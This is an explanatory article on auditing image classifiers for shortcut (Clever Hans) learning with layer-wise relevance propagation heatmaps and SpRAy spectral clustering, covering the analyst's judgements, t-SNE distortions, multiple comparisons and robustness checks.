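# Interpreting clusters of model explanations: what the human analyst decides and where that judgement fails

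## What explanation clusters are and what they leave to the analyst

An explanation cluster is a group of inputs that a machine-learning model appears to handle similarly, judging by explanations of its outputs. Researchers use these clusters to audit models, mostly image classifiers, and check whether correct answers on test data rest on reasons that will hold elsewhere. Software computes an explanation for every image in a collection and groups the explanations by similarity. A human analyst then looks at each group and interprets it.

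The explanations are usually attribution maps, which score how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. For an image, the parts are pixels, so the scores form a heatmap the same size as the original, and the analyst can compare the two. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) uses lighthouse photographs as an example (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence). In the heatmaps, pixels that count towards "lighthouse" are red to yellow, pixels that count against it are blue, and irrelevant pixels are black.

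Most audits of this kind search for Clever Hans behaviour, in which a model gets right answers through a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no valid connection to the task. The name comes from a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching the reactions of the people around it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many seemingly separate failures of deep learning are symptoms of shortcut learning, and pointed to related problems in animal psychology and education. A later review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, lists cases from many fields, such as background textures in photographs, hospital identifiers in medical scans, and patterns in the wording of prompts to language models. Training sets can run to millions of samples and,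 as *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) points out, may contain artefacts that nobody has noticed.

Test accuracy seldom reveals a shortcut, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same misleading feature. A heatmap can reveal one, but only for a single prediction. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a few sensible heatmaps cannot show that a model is free of shortcuts, because many inputs lack the misleading feature and the model may behave well on those.

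The standard example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of its horse pictures have a source tag at the bottom, a small copyright mark from one horse-themed picture site. An analyst who draws five horse pictures at random has roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing no tag. If a shortcut appears in only one picture in a hundred, an analyst who looks at a hundred heatmaps still has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. Even that figure assumes the analyst would recognise the shortcut on sight, and nobody reads thousands of heatmaps that attentively.

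### How relevance propagation makes an attribution map

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the attribution method on which the best-known explanation clusters rest. LRP extends to complicated models a way of dividing the output into input contributions that is easy to see in a linear model. A linear model multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products, so input i contributes exactly wᵢxᵢ, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* (Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) explains. With inputs 2 and 3, and weights 4 and −1, the contributions are 8 and −3, and the output is 5. According to *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017), a positive score counts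 for the decision, a negative score counts against it, and a score near zero means that the input had little bearing on it.

A deep network has no single list of weights to consult. LRP therefore works backwards through the layers. It takes the model's output f(x) as a fixed quantity of "relevance" and shares it out, each neuron passing its portion down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

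Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the layer above. If neuron j holds a relevance of 8 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons below, those two get 6 and 2. The procedure repeats until it reaches the pixels. Since every layer hands on all that it received, the pixel scores add up to the model's output:

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

This is the conservation rule. It sets LRP apart from gradient methods, which measure how the output would shift under a small change to a pixel rather than dividing up the output. One of several LRP variants adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the division stable, so the sum holds only approximately.

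Conservation gives each place in the image a definite share of the output, but it does not show which property of that place mattered. A high score on a patch of tissue may come from its texture or its colour, and Delzer and Bender note that heatmaps are a poor guide when two such features overlap in the same pixels. The sharpness of the map also depends on the model. Some older classifiers first compute summary statistics over small regions, and for these LRP can only spread a region's score evenly over its pixels.

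### How SpRAy sorts the maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to automate the sorting of the heatmaps. They ran it on one class at a time to see, for example, how many different ways the model arrives at "horse" when shown pictures of horses.

The procedure first computes an LRP map for each image, then shrinks all the maps to a common size by adding up the scores inside each cell of a grid. The main experiments used a 20 by 20 grid, whose 400 cell scores add up to the same total as the pixel scores, so conservation still holds. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave the same qualitative results.

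The next step is to build a similarity graph. Each map is a point, and two maps are linked if either is among the other's k nearest neighbours, where k is the logarithm of the number of images (about six for 300 images, if the logarithm is natural). Two maps count as near if their scores fall in much the same grid cells, and the procedure uses no other sense of similarity.

Spectral clustering, which gives SpRAy its name, looks for groups in this graph that have many links inside them and few between them. Let W be the table of links, with wᵢⱼ = 1 where a link joins maps i and j and 0 elsewhere, and let D be the diagonal table of each map's number of links. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W. An eigenvector v of L assigns a number vᵢ to each map i so that multiplying the list by L only rescales it, and the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. For a list of unit length, λ equals the sum of wᵢⱼ(vᵢ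 − vⱼ)² over all links, so a small eigenvalue means that linked maps have nearly equal numbers. If the graph has two separate pieces, we can give every map in one piece the same nonzero number and every map in the other zero. No link then joins unequal numbers, so λ is zero. Each piece provides one such list, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces.

If four maps form two pairs, with a link of weight 1 within each pair and none between them, the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian L are 0, 0, 2 and 2. There is one zero for each group, followed by a jump. If a link of weight 0.1 then joins one map from each pair, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is exactly zero because the graph is now connected, but the jump after the second value remains. Practitioners call such a jump an eigengap and take the number of eigenvalues before it as the number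 of clusters.

Real heatmaps behave like the second case at best. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this using points drawn from four bell-shaped distributions. The gap after the fourth eigenvalue is obvious when the distributions are narrow, but no clear gap remains once they overlap considerably, even though there are still four of them. The example follows *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007), which gives the general rule that the eigengap works for well-pronounced clusters and is ambiguous when the clusters themselves are ambiguous.

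Each map can now be described by its entries in the first few eigenvectors, a much shorter description called an embedding. An ordinary clustering method then divides the maps into groups. K-means, for example, places k centres and assigns every point to the nearest one. The analyst can also rank classes by the sizes of their eigengaps and start with the most suspicious one.

An optional last step uses t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) to plot the maps in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay close together. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours each point takes into account; it was 7 for the horse images. Lapuschkin and colleagues say the plot is not strictly part of the analysis, but it is usually what a person sees first.

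### Four groups of horse pictures

The horse experiment compared two classifiers. One was a deep neural network first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses many local descriptions of an image into one long vector and applies a linear model to it. Average precision on horses, which measures how well a model ranks true horse pictures above the rest, was nearly equal, at 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector model, so those figures alone gave little reason to prefer either.

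The network's heatmaps and the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps clustered differently. For the network's heatmaps, the largest gap came right after the first eigenvalue, which indicates one connected mass without distinct groups. The same was true of the raw photographs. The Fisher vector heatmaps had visible gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. These groups therefore came from how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs. Clustering the photographs themselves would have missed these groups, because it sorted the photographs by scene and colour instead.

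Lapuschkin and colleagues describe four strategies in the Fisher vector model's clusters:

- it detects a horse and rider;
- it detects a source tag in portrait-format images;
- it detects wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding;
- it detects a source tag in landscape-format images.

SpRAy returned only a cluster number for each image, a list of eigenvalues and, with the optional plot, a position for each image. The researchers wrote those descriptions after opening the images and heatmaps in each group and seeing what recurred. The two source-tag clusters show this division of labour most clearly. A person would see both as one strategy, reliance on the copyright mark. The algorithm separated them, probably because squeezing tall and wide pictures into the same square grid leaves the tag with a different shape or position in each. The analyst supplied the concept "source tag",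 which joins the two groups. The hurdle description involves a different sort of choice, because it puts the hurdles and whatever else belongs to a riding tournament under one heading.

The researchers also knew what to expect. Earlier inspection of single heatmaps had shown that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag, and editing the tag out of a horse picture or pasting it onto a car had shown its effect on the prediction. The horse result is therefore good evidence that SpRAy can find a known shortcut again, but a weak test of whether a person can read an unfamiliar cluster. A second case in the same paper, in which a network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding at the image border, is a better test because manual inspection had missed it.

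After listing the four strategies, Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy provides this summary "without any human interaction". Elsewhere, including in the abstract, they call the method "semi-automated", and the procedure they describe ends with the user inspecting the detected clusters. "Semi-automated" is accurate, because the grouping can run unattended once somebody has chosen the settings, but a person still has to say what the strategies are. Anders and colleagues, who built software for running SpRAy and browsing its results, make the more modest claim that the method automates "large parts" of the workload.

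The analyst sometimes has to do the grouping as well. Delzer and Bender applied SpRAy to five image datasets in which they knew the misleading feature in advance, and tried four automatic clustering methods on the embeddings. The automatic groups almost never matched the known ones well enough to use. Looking at the plots and drawing the groups by hand worked better. The test conditions were severe, because in most of the datasets the rarest combination of label and misleading feature made up one per cent of a thousand images. An audit of a real model may well face the same conditions, since rare groups are often the ones that matter.

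### The three judgements

When an analyst opens a SpRAy result, the browser tool of Anders and colleagues lets them compare the original images, their heatmaps, the two-dimensional plot, the cluster labels and some overall scores. To reach a finding about the model, the analyst then has to make three judgements, each of which depends on the one before.

The analyst has to decide whether a visible cluster reflects something in the model or something in the settings. A clustering method set to return four groups will return four, whether or not the maps fall into four. In the horse case, there were gaps after both the third and the fourth eigenvalue, so the spectrum alone did not determine the number of groups. The paper's appendix identifies two well-defined groups apart from the main cloud, both source-tag groups, and discusses the hurdle pictures separately.

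The images in a cluster have similar heatmaps, and the analyst must state a hypothesis about which feature of the images makes the model treat them alike. A source tag is an easy case because it is small and sits near a corner, away from the horse, where a bright patch on the heatmap has few possible explanations. The hurdle pictures are harder because the fence, the rider and the arena appear together, and a coarse heatmap does not separate them cleanly.

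The analyst has to decide whether the cause of a cluster is a fault, since many clusters are harmless. When Lapuschkin and colleagues ran SpRAy on 931 moments from one session of the video game Breakout, the groups followed the phases of play and revealed nothing to repair. A large group came from the early game, when the wall of bricks was mostly intact, and a smaller one came from the end, when the program had dug a tunnel and was keeping the ball above the wall. In the horse data, the same kind of output pointed to a model that would fail on horses without a copyright mark.

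The case for needing a human is strong for this last judgement. SpRAy works from a model, a set of images and their labels, and none of these specifies what a horse classifier ought to use. In PASCAL VOC the tag does occur with horses, and Lapuschkin and colleagues grant that inferring a horse from the tag is completely valid within such a dataset. The inference is a mistake only given a fact the data leave out, that horses in a field have no copyright marks. A better algorithm run on the same images will not produce that fact, so a person has to supply it, either during the analysis or by writing it down for the software beforehand.

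Judging a cluster often takes specialist knowledge. One of Delzer and Bender's datasets consists of microscope images of ovarian follicles, which a model must sort into primordial and growing. Size predicts the answer well, because 459 of the 576 growing follicles are large, compared with 155 of the 931 primordial ones, but the valid criterion is the number of cell layers around the follicle. A layperson might well accept a cluster in which the model relied on size, since growing things get bigger. Delzer and Bender therefore assume an analyst who knows the field well enough to tell a valid strategy from a Clever Hans one. Lapuschkin and colleagues are a little more hopeful about non-experts, who they think can still use explanations to notice erratic behaviour, even when they cannot interpret it. That seems right for a bright patch in an empty corner of an image, but much less so for the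 follicles.

The verdict can also depend on the model's intended use. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that had learned to play a pinball video game by nudging the virtual table and ignoring the flippers. This is an excellent strategy for getting a high score in that game, but on a physical pinball machine a few such shoves would trip the tilt mechanism and end the ball.

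## Choosing which picture of the clusters to look at

The analyst sees a cluster through one of the many pictures that the software can draw of it. A different setting can split a cluster, merge it with its neighbour or remove it from view, even though the model and the images stay the same. The analyst therefore chooses a picture before making the three judgements, and that choice affects all of them.

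### The screen and the software behind it

The software by Anders and colleagues comes in three packages. Zennit computes the attribution maps, CoRelAy embeds and clusters them, and ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser. PLOS ONE published an expanded account of the software in January 2026.

ViRelAy links the images, heatmaps, plot, cluster labels and summary scores on one screen. The plot fills the middle, with one point per image and one colour per cluster. When the analyst selects points, the corresponding images appear at the bottom, either as they are, as heatmaps, or as heatmaps laid over a grey copy of the image. The analyst can use menus to change the class, clustering and embedding, and tabs to switch to another dataset or attribution method.

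CoRelAy lets an analyst produce alternative pictures quickly. It stores the result of each step, so changing the number of clusters does not require new heatmaps or eigenvectors. The sample program that Anders and colleagues printed in their earlier preprint computes eight eigenvectors, one t-SNE plot and 18 k-means clusterings, with 2 to 19 clusters. The caption says 2 to 20, but a Python range leaves out its endpoint. An analyst can flick through the clusterings and notice at once that a group exists only at, say, seven clusters, but can just as easily keep flicking until something looks interesting.

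### Settings that change the clusters

The attribution method determines what is being clustered. LRP is a family of rules. According to Anders and colleagues, the most basic rule is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient, and it gives poor, noisy maps. A variant with a small constant in the denominator also absorbs weak or contradictory contributions. Another favours positive contributions and gives steadier maps, and a third spreads relevance evenly over a layer's inputs, which controls how coarse the heatmap looks. Current practice assigns different rules to different layers. Zennit includes the recommended combinations, so one of them is a good starting point. The analyst must also decide whether to explain the score for the true label or the predicted label, since these give different maps when, for example, the model mistakes a horse for a cow.

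Shrinking the maps to a coarse grid reduces computing time and makes small shifts in position matter less, whereas a fine grid keeps small features apart. The choice of grid made little difference for the horse pictures. Adding up the scores for red, green and blue at each pixel, as people often do when drawing heatmaps, is riskier because it discards information about colour. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* kept the colour channels separate in an experiment with handwritten digits because the planted shortcut was a colour.

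Attribution methods can score the values in a network's intermediate layers as well as the input pixels. Deeper layers represent more abstract features, which may appear in different places in different images. In the same paper, the researchers compared clusters at the input with clusters at several intermediate layers of VGG16, a standard image classifier, for three ImageNet classes. For "laptop" and "mountain bike", the clusters separated best at the input. The most distinct laptop cluster contained the same computer rendered from the same angle on a white background, and the images in the mountain-bike cluster shared a grey border and a watermark. For "swimming trunks", the clusters separated best at the fourth layer. The two most distinct clusters there contained good pictures of swimming trunks, and the third contained bare male torsos, which the researchers judged to be a shortcut.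 An analyst who looked only at the input layer, or only at the most distinct cluster, might well have missed that shortcut.

Clustering also needs a measure of similarity. Many versions of spectral clustering use a graded one:

s = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between two maps, and the width σ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. If a map has one neighbour at distance 1 and another at distance 2, then σ = 1 gives similarities of 0.61 and 0.14, so the nearer neighbour counts more than four times as much. With σ = 2 the similarities are 0.88 and 0.61, and the nearer neighbour counts less than one and a half times as much. The clear separation at σ = 1 nearly disappears at σ = 2, although the distances are the same. A narrow width brings out small, tight groups at the risk of breaking up large ones, while a wide one keeps large groups whole at the risk of merging small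 ones.

Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided σ by linking each map to its k nearest neighbours, but the choice of k has much the same effect. Suppose k is 6 and a shortcut affects only five images. Each of the five can link to only four others in the group, so at least two of its six links must lead outside it, and the group cannot form a separate piece of the graph. A smaller k would allow the group to separate, but would also leave more accidental fragments.

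A clear eigengap suggests how many eigenvectors to keep and how many clusters to use. Without one, the analyst has to choose both numbers. Keeping too few eigenvectors can hide a small group, while keeping too many adds directions that contain mostly noise. If the analyst uses too few clusters, the images that show a rare shortcut are merged with most of the others. Using too many splits coherent groups.

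*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced a separability score, τ, to make this choice depend less on visual judgement. For each clustering, the score compares how far apart the clusters lie with how widely each one spreads. The researchers average it over several clusterings so that the result doesn't depend on a single number of clusters. They used τ to rank all 1,000 ImageNet classes, then checked the ranking by looking for shortcuts in the 20 highest classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones. A high score was a strong sign of a shortcut, but a low score did not rule one out, and in the random and lowest groups the ranking did little better than chance. The researchers judged the ranking against their own reading of the images, which they call subjective.

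Planting a shortcut gives a firmer test, because the right answer is known. In the digit experiment, the researchers coloured a fifth of the images of one digit, trained a model on the result, and repeated this for all ten digits. Six digits showed a clear split between coloured and plain images, with a high τ. The digit 8 did not, although its model readily mistook other coloured digits for an 8. Anders and colleagues ran a similar check on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by putting a tiny grey box on half the training photographs of one class and testing the model on photographs where the box appeared on the other class. Accuracy fell for every model, so all of them had used the box, but τ rose considerably only in some set-ups. A picture without visible groups is therefore weak evidence that a model has no shortcut.

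The last choice is the plotting method. ViRelAy's *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, the program's official guide, says that the best embedding depends on the project, and for the horse pictures it prefers the grouping visible in the t-SNE plot to the k-means labels. Looking at a plot as well as the eigenvalues can help. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the Fisher vector model partly recognised aeroplanes by empty, uniform background, mainly in the upper half of the image. This showed up in the t-SNE plot on closer inspection but was less apparent in the eigenvalues. However, a t-SNE plot can also show separations that are barely present in the data.

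### What the plot does not preserve

t-SNE starts by turning distances into shares. For each point i, it gives every other point j a share of i's attention:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

This is the similarity formula from above, divided by its total over all other points so that the shares add up to 1. Each point has its own width σᵢ, which the program adjusts until the point has roughly as many effective neighbours as the perplexity setting specifies. The program then makes the shares symmetrical, computes similar quantities for the points on the page, and moves those points until the two sets agree as well as possible. It does this by minimising the sum of P log(P/Q) over all pairs, where P is a pair's share in the data and Q is its share on the page.

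The first step discards information about how spread out each cluster is. If all the distances in a cluster grow tenfold, the widths also grow tenfold and the shares stay the same. A tight cluster of nearly identical heatmaps can therefore take up the same area on the page as a loose cluster of vaguely similar ones.

The picture barely preserves the distances between clusters, because the mismatch is a sum in which each pair's error is weighted by its share in the data. A pair with a share of 0.1 in the data and half that on the page adds 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, to the mismatch. For a pair with a share of 0.0001, the same relative error adds a thousandth of that. Pairs from different clusters have tiny shares, so the mismatch changes little if the program places two clusters at one large distance or another. An analyst should not conclude that two strategies are related because their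 clusters lie side by side.

A wide gap does not even show that the clusters are well separated. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that any clustered t-SNE plot can come from strongly separated data or from data with almost no separation. Suppose each map lies at distance 1 from the others in its cluster and at distance 2 from all the maps outside it. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes these distances to about 10.05 and 10.20, so the maps outside the cluster are now only 1.5 per cent further away than those inside it. But the shares, and therefore the plot, stay the same, because adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies every term in the share formula by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels when we divide.

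Bergam and colleagues measure separation by the silhouette score. For each point, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is the point's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. In the example, the score falls from 0.5 to about 0.01 with no change in the picture. They also built such an impostor from real genetic data on 2,638 cells. Its clusters were much less separated than the original's, but the two t-SNE plots were hard to tell apart.

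An audit can still use t-SNE plots despite this result. The impostor keeps the order of neighbours, so the plot still shows correctly which points are closest to which. Earlier theorems, which Bergam and colleagues summarise, also show that t-SNE draws separate clusters when the data contain sufficiently well-separated ones. An analyst can therefore use a plot to decide which images to open together, but not to judge how differently the model treats two groups.

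Plots can also misrepresent cluster membership in other ways. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart, so there were no groups. By changing the distances by one per cent or less, in different carefully chosen ways, they obtained very different plots. In another experiment, they drew points from two clearly distinct clusters in many dimensions and added a single point at the centre of the data. The two clusters vanished from the plot. In many dimensions, such a central point can be the nearest neighbour of every other point. These experiments show that small changes to the data can greatly change the plot, although real data do not usually contain points placed deliberately to cause this.

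A search for shortcuts often starts from small groups that lie far from the rest, but t-SNE is poor at showing them. Bergam and colleagues proved that it cannot draw one point as extremely far from all the others, whatever the data. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. A handful of images that the model treats very strangely may therefore look normal on the plot.

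UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), the main alternative, also builds its picture from near neighbours, so the same cautions apply. Bergam and colleagues cite a study of single-cell genetics by Chari and Pachter, who found that both methods often misrepresented neighbourhoods and clusters. They also cite a 2026 proof by Snoeck and colleagues that any method for drawing data in a fixed number of dimensions will misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all inputs.

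Running the program again is only a partial check. Both methods normally involve chance, and *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that on some datasets the clusters and outliers change from run to run. On others the plots are extremely stable even though they are fitting noise, so getting the same clusters five times doesn't show that they are real. As an example of a misleading plot, the paper cites a study that aims to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. The study was criticised for a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race, in which the apparently well-defined clusters were an artefact of the method.

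These warnings come mostly from genetics and synthetic data, and how well they apply to explanation clusters depends on what is plotted. The original SpRAy plots used the links between maps. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* used each map's eigenvector entries instead. The near-equal distances that make t-SNE so unstable are typical of data with many dimensions, so a plot made from eight numbers per map is probably less affected than one made from 400 grid cells. The paper made the change so that the plotted groups would correspond closely to the cluster labels. This makes the plot easier to read, but because the groups and labels match by design, their agreement doesn't give the analyst independent evidence for the clusters.

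### How many pictures, and how many accidents

Even if misleading pictures are rare, an analyst who looks at enough of them will find some. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. Suppose an analyst uses the 18 clusterings from CoRelAy's sample program, three network layers, two plotting methods and the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC:

18 × 3 × 2 × 20 = 2,160 pictures

If one picture in a hundred shows a convincing group that corresponds to nothing in the model, about 22 pictures will be misleading. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the same settings give 108,000 pictures, of which about 1,080 will be misleading. The rate of one in a hundred is invented, and the true rate for explanation clusters may be higher or lower.

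The pictures are not independent, because they all come from the same images and the same model. This doesn't change the expected number of chance patterns, but it makes the same pattern likely to recur across pictures. A chance group of similar heatmaps is likely to appear at eight, nine and ten clusters, and in both plots. An analyst who sees it in a dozen pictures may take each one as separate confirmation.

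Nobody studies all 2,160 pictures with equal care, either. People stop at the one with the most clearly separated clusters, and exaggerated separation looks the same as real separation. Choosing this way therefore favors both real structure and distortion. This did no harm in the horse example because everyone already knew about the source tags, but in a new audit nobody has such knowledge to check the clusters against.

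*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* identifies multiple comparisons and confirmation bias as the two errors to expect when a plot does not show how unstable it is. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a review of practice in biology, chemistry, physics and business, found that researchers often use such plots both to explore data and to confirm what they think they have found, in ways that may lead to bias or spurious readings. This is a problem because a plot that suggested an idea will seem to support it. The review also found that researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. PCA projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most. It does not inflate gaps as t-SNE does, but it can hide a group that differs from the rest only in a direction it has dropped.

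### Fixing the settings and checking that a cluster survives

The most effective way to reduce the number of pictures that mislead by chance is to choose one picture per class before opening any images. The analyst writes down the attribution rule, the label to explain, the layer, the grid, the number of neighbours, the number of eigenvectors, a rule for the number of clusters and the plotting method, with a reason for each. With 20 classes, the analyst then has 20 pictures and, at the invented rate, should expect 0.2 misleading ones instead of 22.

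Published defaults are useful here because nobody chose them with these particular images in mind. Lapuschkin and colleagues took their number of neighbours from a general recommendation for spectral clustering. If the defaults work badly, the analyst can tune the settings on a model with a planted shortcut, such as the coloured digits or the grey box, where they know what the clusters should reveal, and then use those settings unchanged in the real audit. The analyst can still explore further, and a search for unknown faults will often require it. But if a cluster turned up on the fortieth attempt, the report should say so.

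Somebody has to keep a log of every picture opened, including those that showed nothing. ViRelAy can export the selected analysis, class, clustering, embedding, display settings and points to a file, so that a colleague can reopen exactly the same view, but the file does not record the views the analyst rejected. The log should also contain the random seeds and the code itself, because a description of the code may not match it. In one harmless case, the caption gives the number of clusters as 20, but the program below it stops at 19.

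Once a cluster looks interesting, the analyst can test whether it survives a change of settings. It is sensible to change one setting at a time (a few more neighbours, one cluster fewer, a finer grid) and check whether the same images stay together. Comparing lists of members is better than comparing plots, because a plot's layout can change completely while the membership stays the same, or look the same while images move to another cluster. The analyst should choose the range of settings beforehand, because otherwise it is tempting to stop at the first setting that breaks the cluster and dismiss that setting as unreasonable.

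Resampling checks whether the cluster depends on a few particular images. The analyst draws, say, 80 per cent of the images at random, clusters them again with the same settings, finds the new cluster most similar to the old one, and repeats this perhaps a hundred times. A common measure of similarity is the Jaccard overlap, the number of images in both clusters divided by the number in either. If the random draw includes 32 of the original cluster's 40 images, and the closest new cluster has 30 images, 27 of them from the original, the overlap is 27 / (32 + 30 − 27), or 0.77. An overlap that stays high across the draws means that the cluster does not depend on a few images.

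A cluster can pass all these checks and still be unimportant or unreal. The most striking ImageNet class in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* was "laptop", because it contained a large group of almost identical pictures. Such a group will appear under nearly any setting, whether or not the model has learned anything wrong from it. A method can also split a continuous cloud of heatmaps in the same arbitrary place every time. To detect that, the analyst needs to compare the real plot with plots that the same settings produce from data without groups, for example by mixing it in among them.

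Small clusters can fail for the opposite reason. If a random draw includes four images from a rare cluster, losing one lowers the overlap to 0.75, and adding an image from outside the cluster to the remaining three lowers it to 0.6. A strict threshold would then discard the rare shortcuts that the audit was meant to find. For a cluster this small, it makes more sense to treat a low overlap as inconclusive, look at all of its images, and test the suspected feature directly on the model.

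## From a cluster to a stated cause

When a cluster persists after a change of settings, the analyst still has to supply a stated cause, which is a hypothesis about the feature that makes the model treat the cluster's images alike. The official ViRelAy guide demonstrates this step on the PASCAL VOC horse pictures and the Fisher vector classifier, and concludes that the classifier relies on copyright notices. The conclusion is right, but several of the inferences behind it would mislead an analyst working on a different model.

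### The guide's analysis, step by step

The guide begins by explaining that distinct clusters can stand for different classification strategies, since the embedding comes from attribution maps. The analyst first looks at the k-means clusters, finds them uninformative, and switches to the groups visible by eye in the t-SNE plot. The switch is defensible, since Delzer and Bender also did better with groups drawn by hand. But the analyst chooses where a visual group ends, so others can't reproduce it from settings as they could a k-means cluster. The guide also gives no test for when a clustering is uninformative.

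Next, the analyst compares classes and looks for small groups that stand apart. "Bird" forms one even cloud, which suggests a "robust and coherent" strategy, according to the guide. "Horse" has several small outlying groups, which according to the guide are possible Clever Hans behaviour, because a few images may share an easily exploited feature. It is reasonable to inspect such groups first, but a small group can also be harmless, as in the Breakout analysis, where the smaller group was just the end of the game.

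The analyst then picks a tear-shaped group and opens one picture. It may not look unusual, so they view several together and see that all of them have a copyright notice at the bottom. Viewing the pictures side by side is good practice because a detail that nobody would notice in one picture stands out when it recurs. Lapuschkin and colleagues suppose that the people who checked the benchmark missed the notices because they were looking at the animals. However, any group of horse pictures has many things in common, and the notice is only the first suspicious one the analyst happened to see.

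Finally, the analyst lays the heatmaps over the photographs. The notices show up bright red and yellow, while the horses have little positive score and sometimes a negative one. The guide calls this "strong evidence" that the notices are a primary feature. It says other outlying groups show the same pattern and concludes that the classifier relies heavily on the notices. That conclusion is fair for the pictures in those groups, but only about a fifth of the horse pictures have a notice, so these groups don't show how the classifier recognises the rest.

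### What the overlay can confirm

The overlay does test the analyst's guess about the notices, which came from looking at the photographs, because bright patches on the horses' heads would have counted against it. But the overlay is not independent evidence about the model, because it displays the same maps that SpRAy used to form the cluster. SpRAy grouped these images because their scores fall in similar places, so the bright patches the analyst sees will also fall in similar places.

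Suppose a class has 300 images, and 40 of their maps have a bright patch in the lower left corner. The patch may be there because the model uses a tag, or because of a quirk in the attribution method. In either case, the clustering groups the same 40 images, and the overlay shows a bright corner in all 40. These overlays don't independently confirm that the model uses the tag, because any error in the maps affects both the cluster and the overlay, and some maps highlight a tag that the model ignores.

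For the horses, earlier tests in which Lapuschkin and colleagues removed or added the tag provided independent evidence. Those tests are the best reason to believe the guide's conclusion, although they aren't part of the guide's argument. An analyst with an unfamiliar cluster would need to run their own intervention test.

### Why a uniform cloud does not show that a model is sound

The guide's reading of the bird class is its most serious mistake. Clustering can only pick up differences between maps, so a shortcut that appears in every image of a class produces no separate group. Write each map as c + uᵢ, where c is a pattern that all the maps share and uᵢ is what is peculiar to image i. The distance between two maps is then

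‖(c + uᵢ) − (c + uⱼ)‖ = ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖

and the shared pattern cancels. Take two maps with three cells each, for the corner with the tag, the head and the legs. If the scores are (9, 1, 0) and (9, 0, 1), the tag accounts for nine-tenths of each output. The distance between the maps is √2, or about 1.41, and it would still be 1.41 if both nines were zeros. The neighbour graph, the eigenvalues and the t-SNE plot all depend on these distances, so none of them can reveal the tag. Rescaling each map before clustering changes the numbers, but a feature that is equally strong in every map still cannot separate them.

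The boat pictures come close to this case. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised almost all of them by the water, and often counted the boats themselves as evidence against "boat". It labelled a picture of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Yet its boat heatmaps formed one main group, with one or two weakly connected smaller ones. The eigenvalues ranked "boat" second, after "horse", among the classes worth a closer look, so the analysis gave some warning. But an analyst who examined only the small groups and assumed the main one was sound would have misjudged most of the class.

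The results for birds don't support the word "robust". The Fisher vector classifier's average precision on birds was 45.9 per cent, its fourth lowest across the 20 classes, compared with 80.8 per cent for the neural network. On horses, where the plot looked suspicious, the Fisher vector classifier had its fourth-highest score. A uniform cloud shows only that the maps are similar, which can happen because the model is consistently right, consistently wrong or consistently dependent on the background.

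The analyst should therefore open a sample from the main cloud as well. If someone has drawn boxes around the objects, as in PASCAL VOC, a simple ratio can also help. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive score outside the box by the average positive score inside it:

μ = (average positive score outside) / (average positive score inside)

If the averages are 0.6 outside the box and 0.2 inside it, the ratio μ is 3, and the model relies mainly on the surroundings. μ was especially high for the Fisher vector classifier on boat images. Because μ doesn't depend on differences between images, it can reveal a background shortcut that the whole class shares, but not a shortcut inside the box, such as a colour cast.

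### One cause in several clusters, several causes in one

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, gives the usual interpretation, that images in the same cluster are associated with "some prototypical decision strategy". However, a cluster can have more than one cause, and the same cause can produce more than one cluster.

One cause can produce several clusters because the software compares maps position by position. If two maps each have a score of 1 in a different grid cell and zeros elsewhere, the distance between them is √2, whether those cells are adjacent or on opposite sides of the image. A tag in the lower left is therefore as different from a tag in the lower right as from a horse's head. Coarser grids and blurring help only with small shifts in position.

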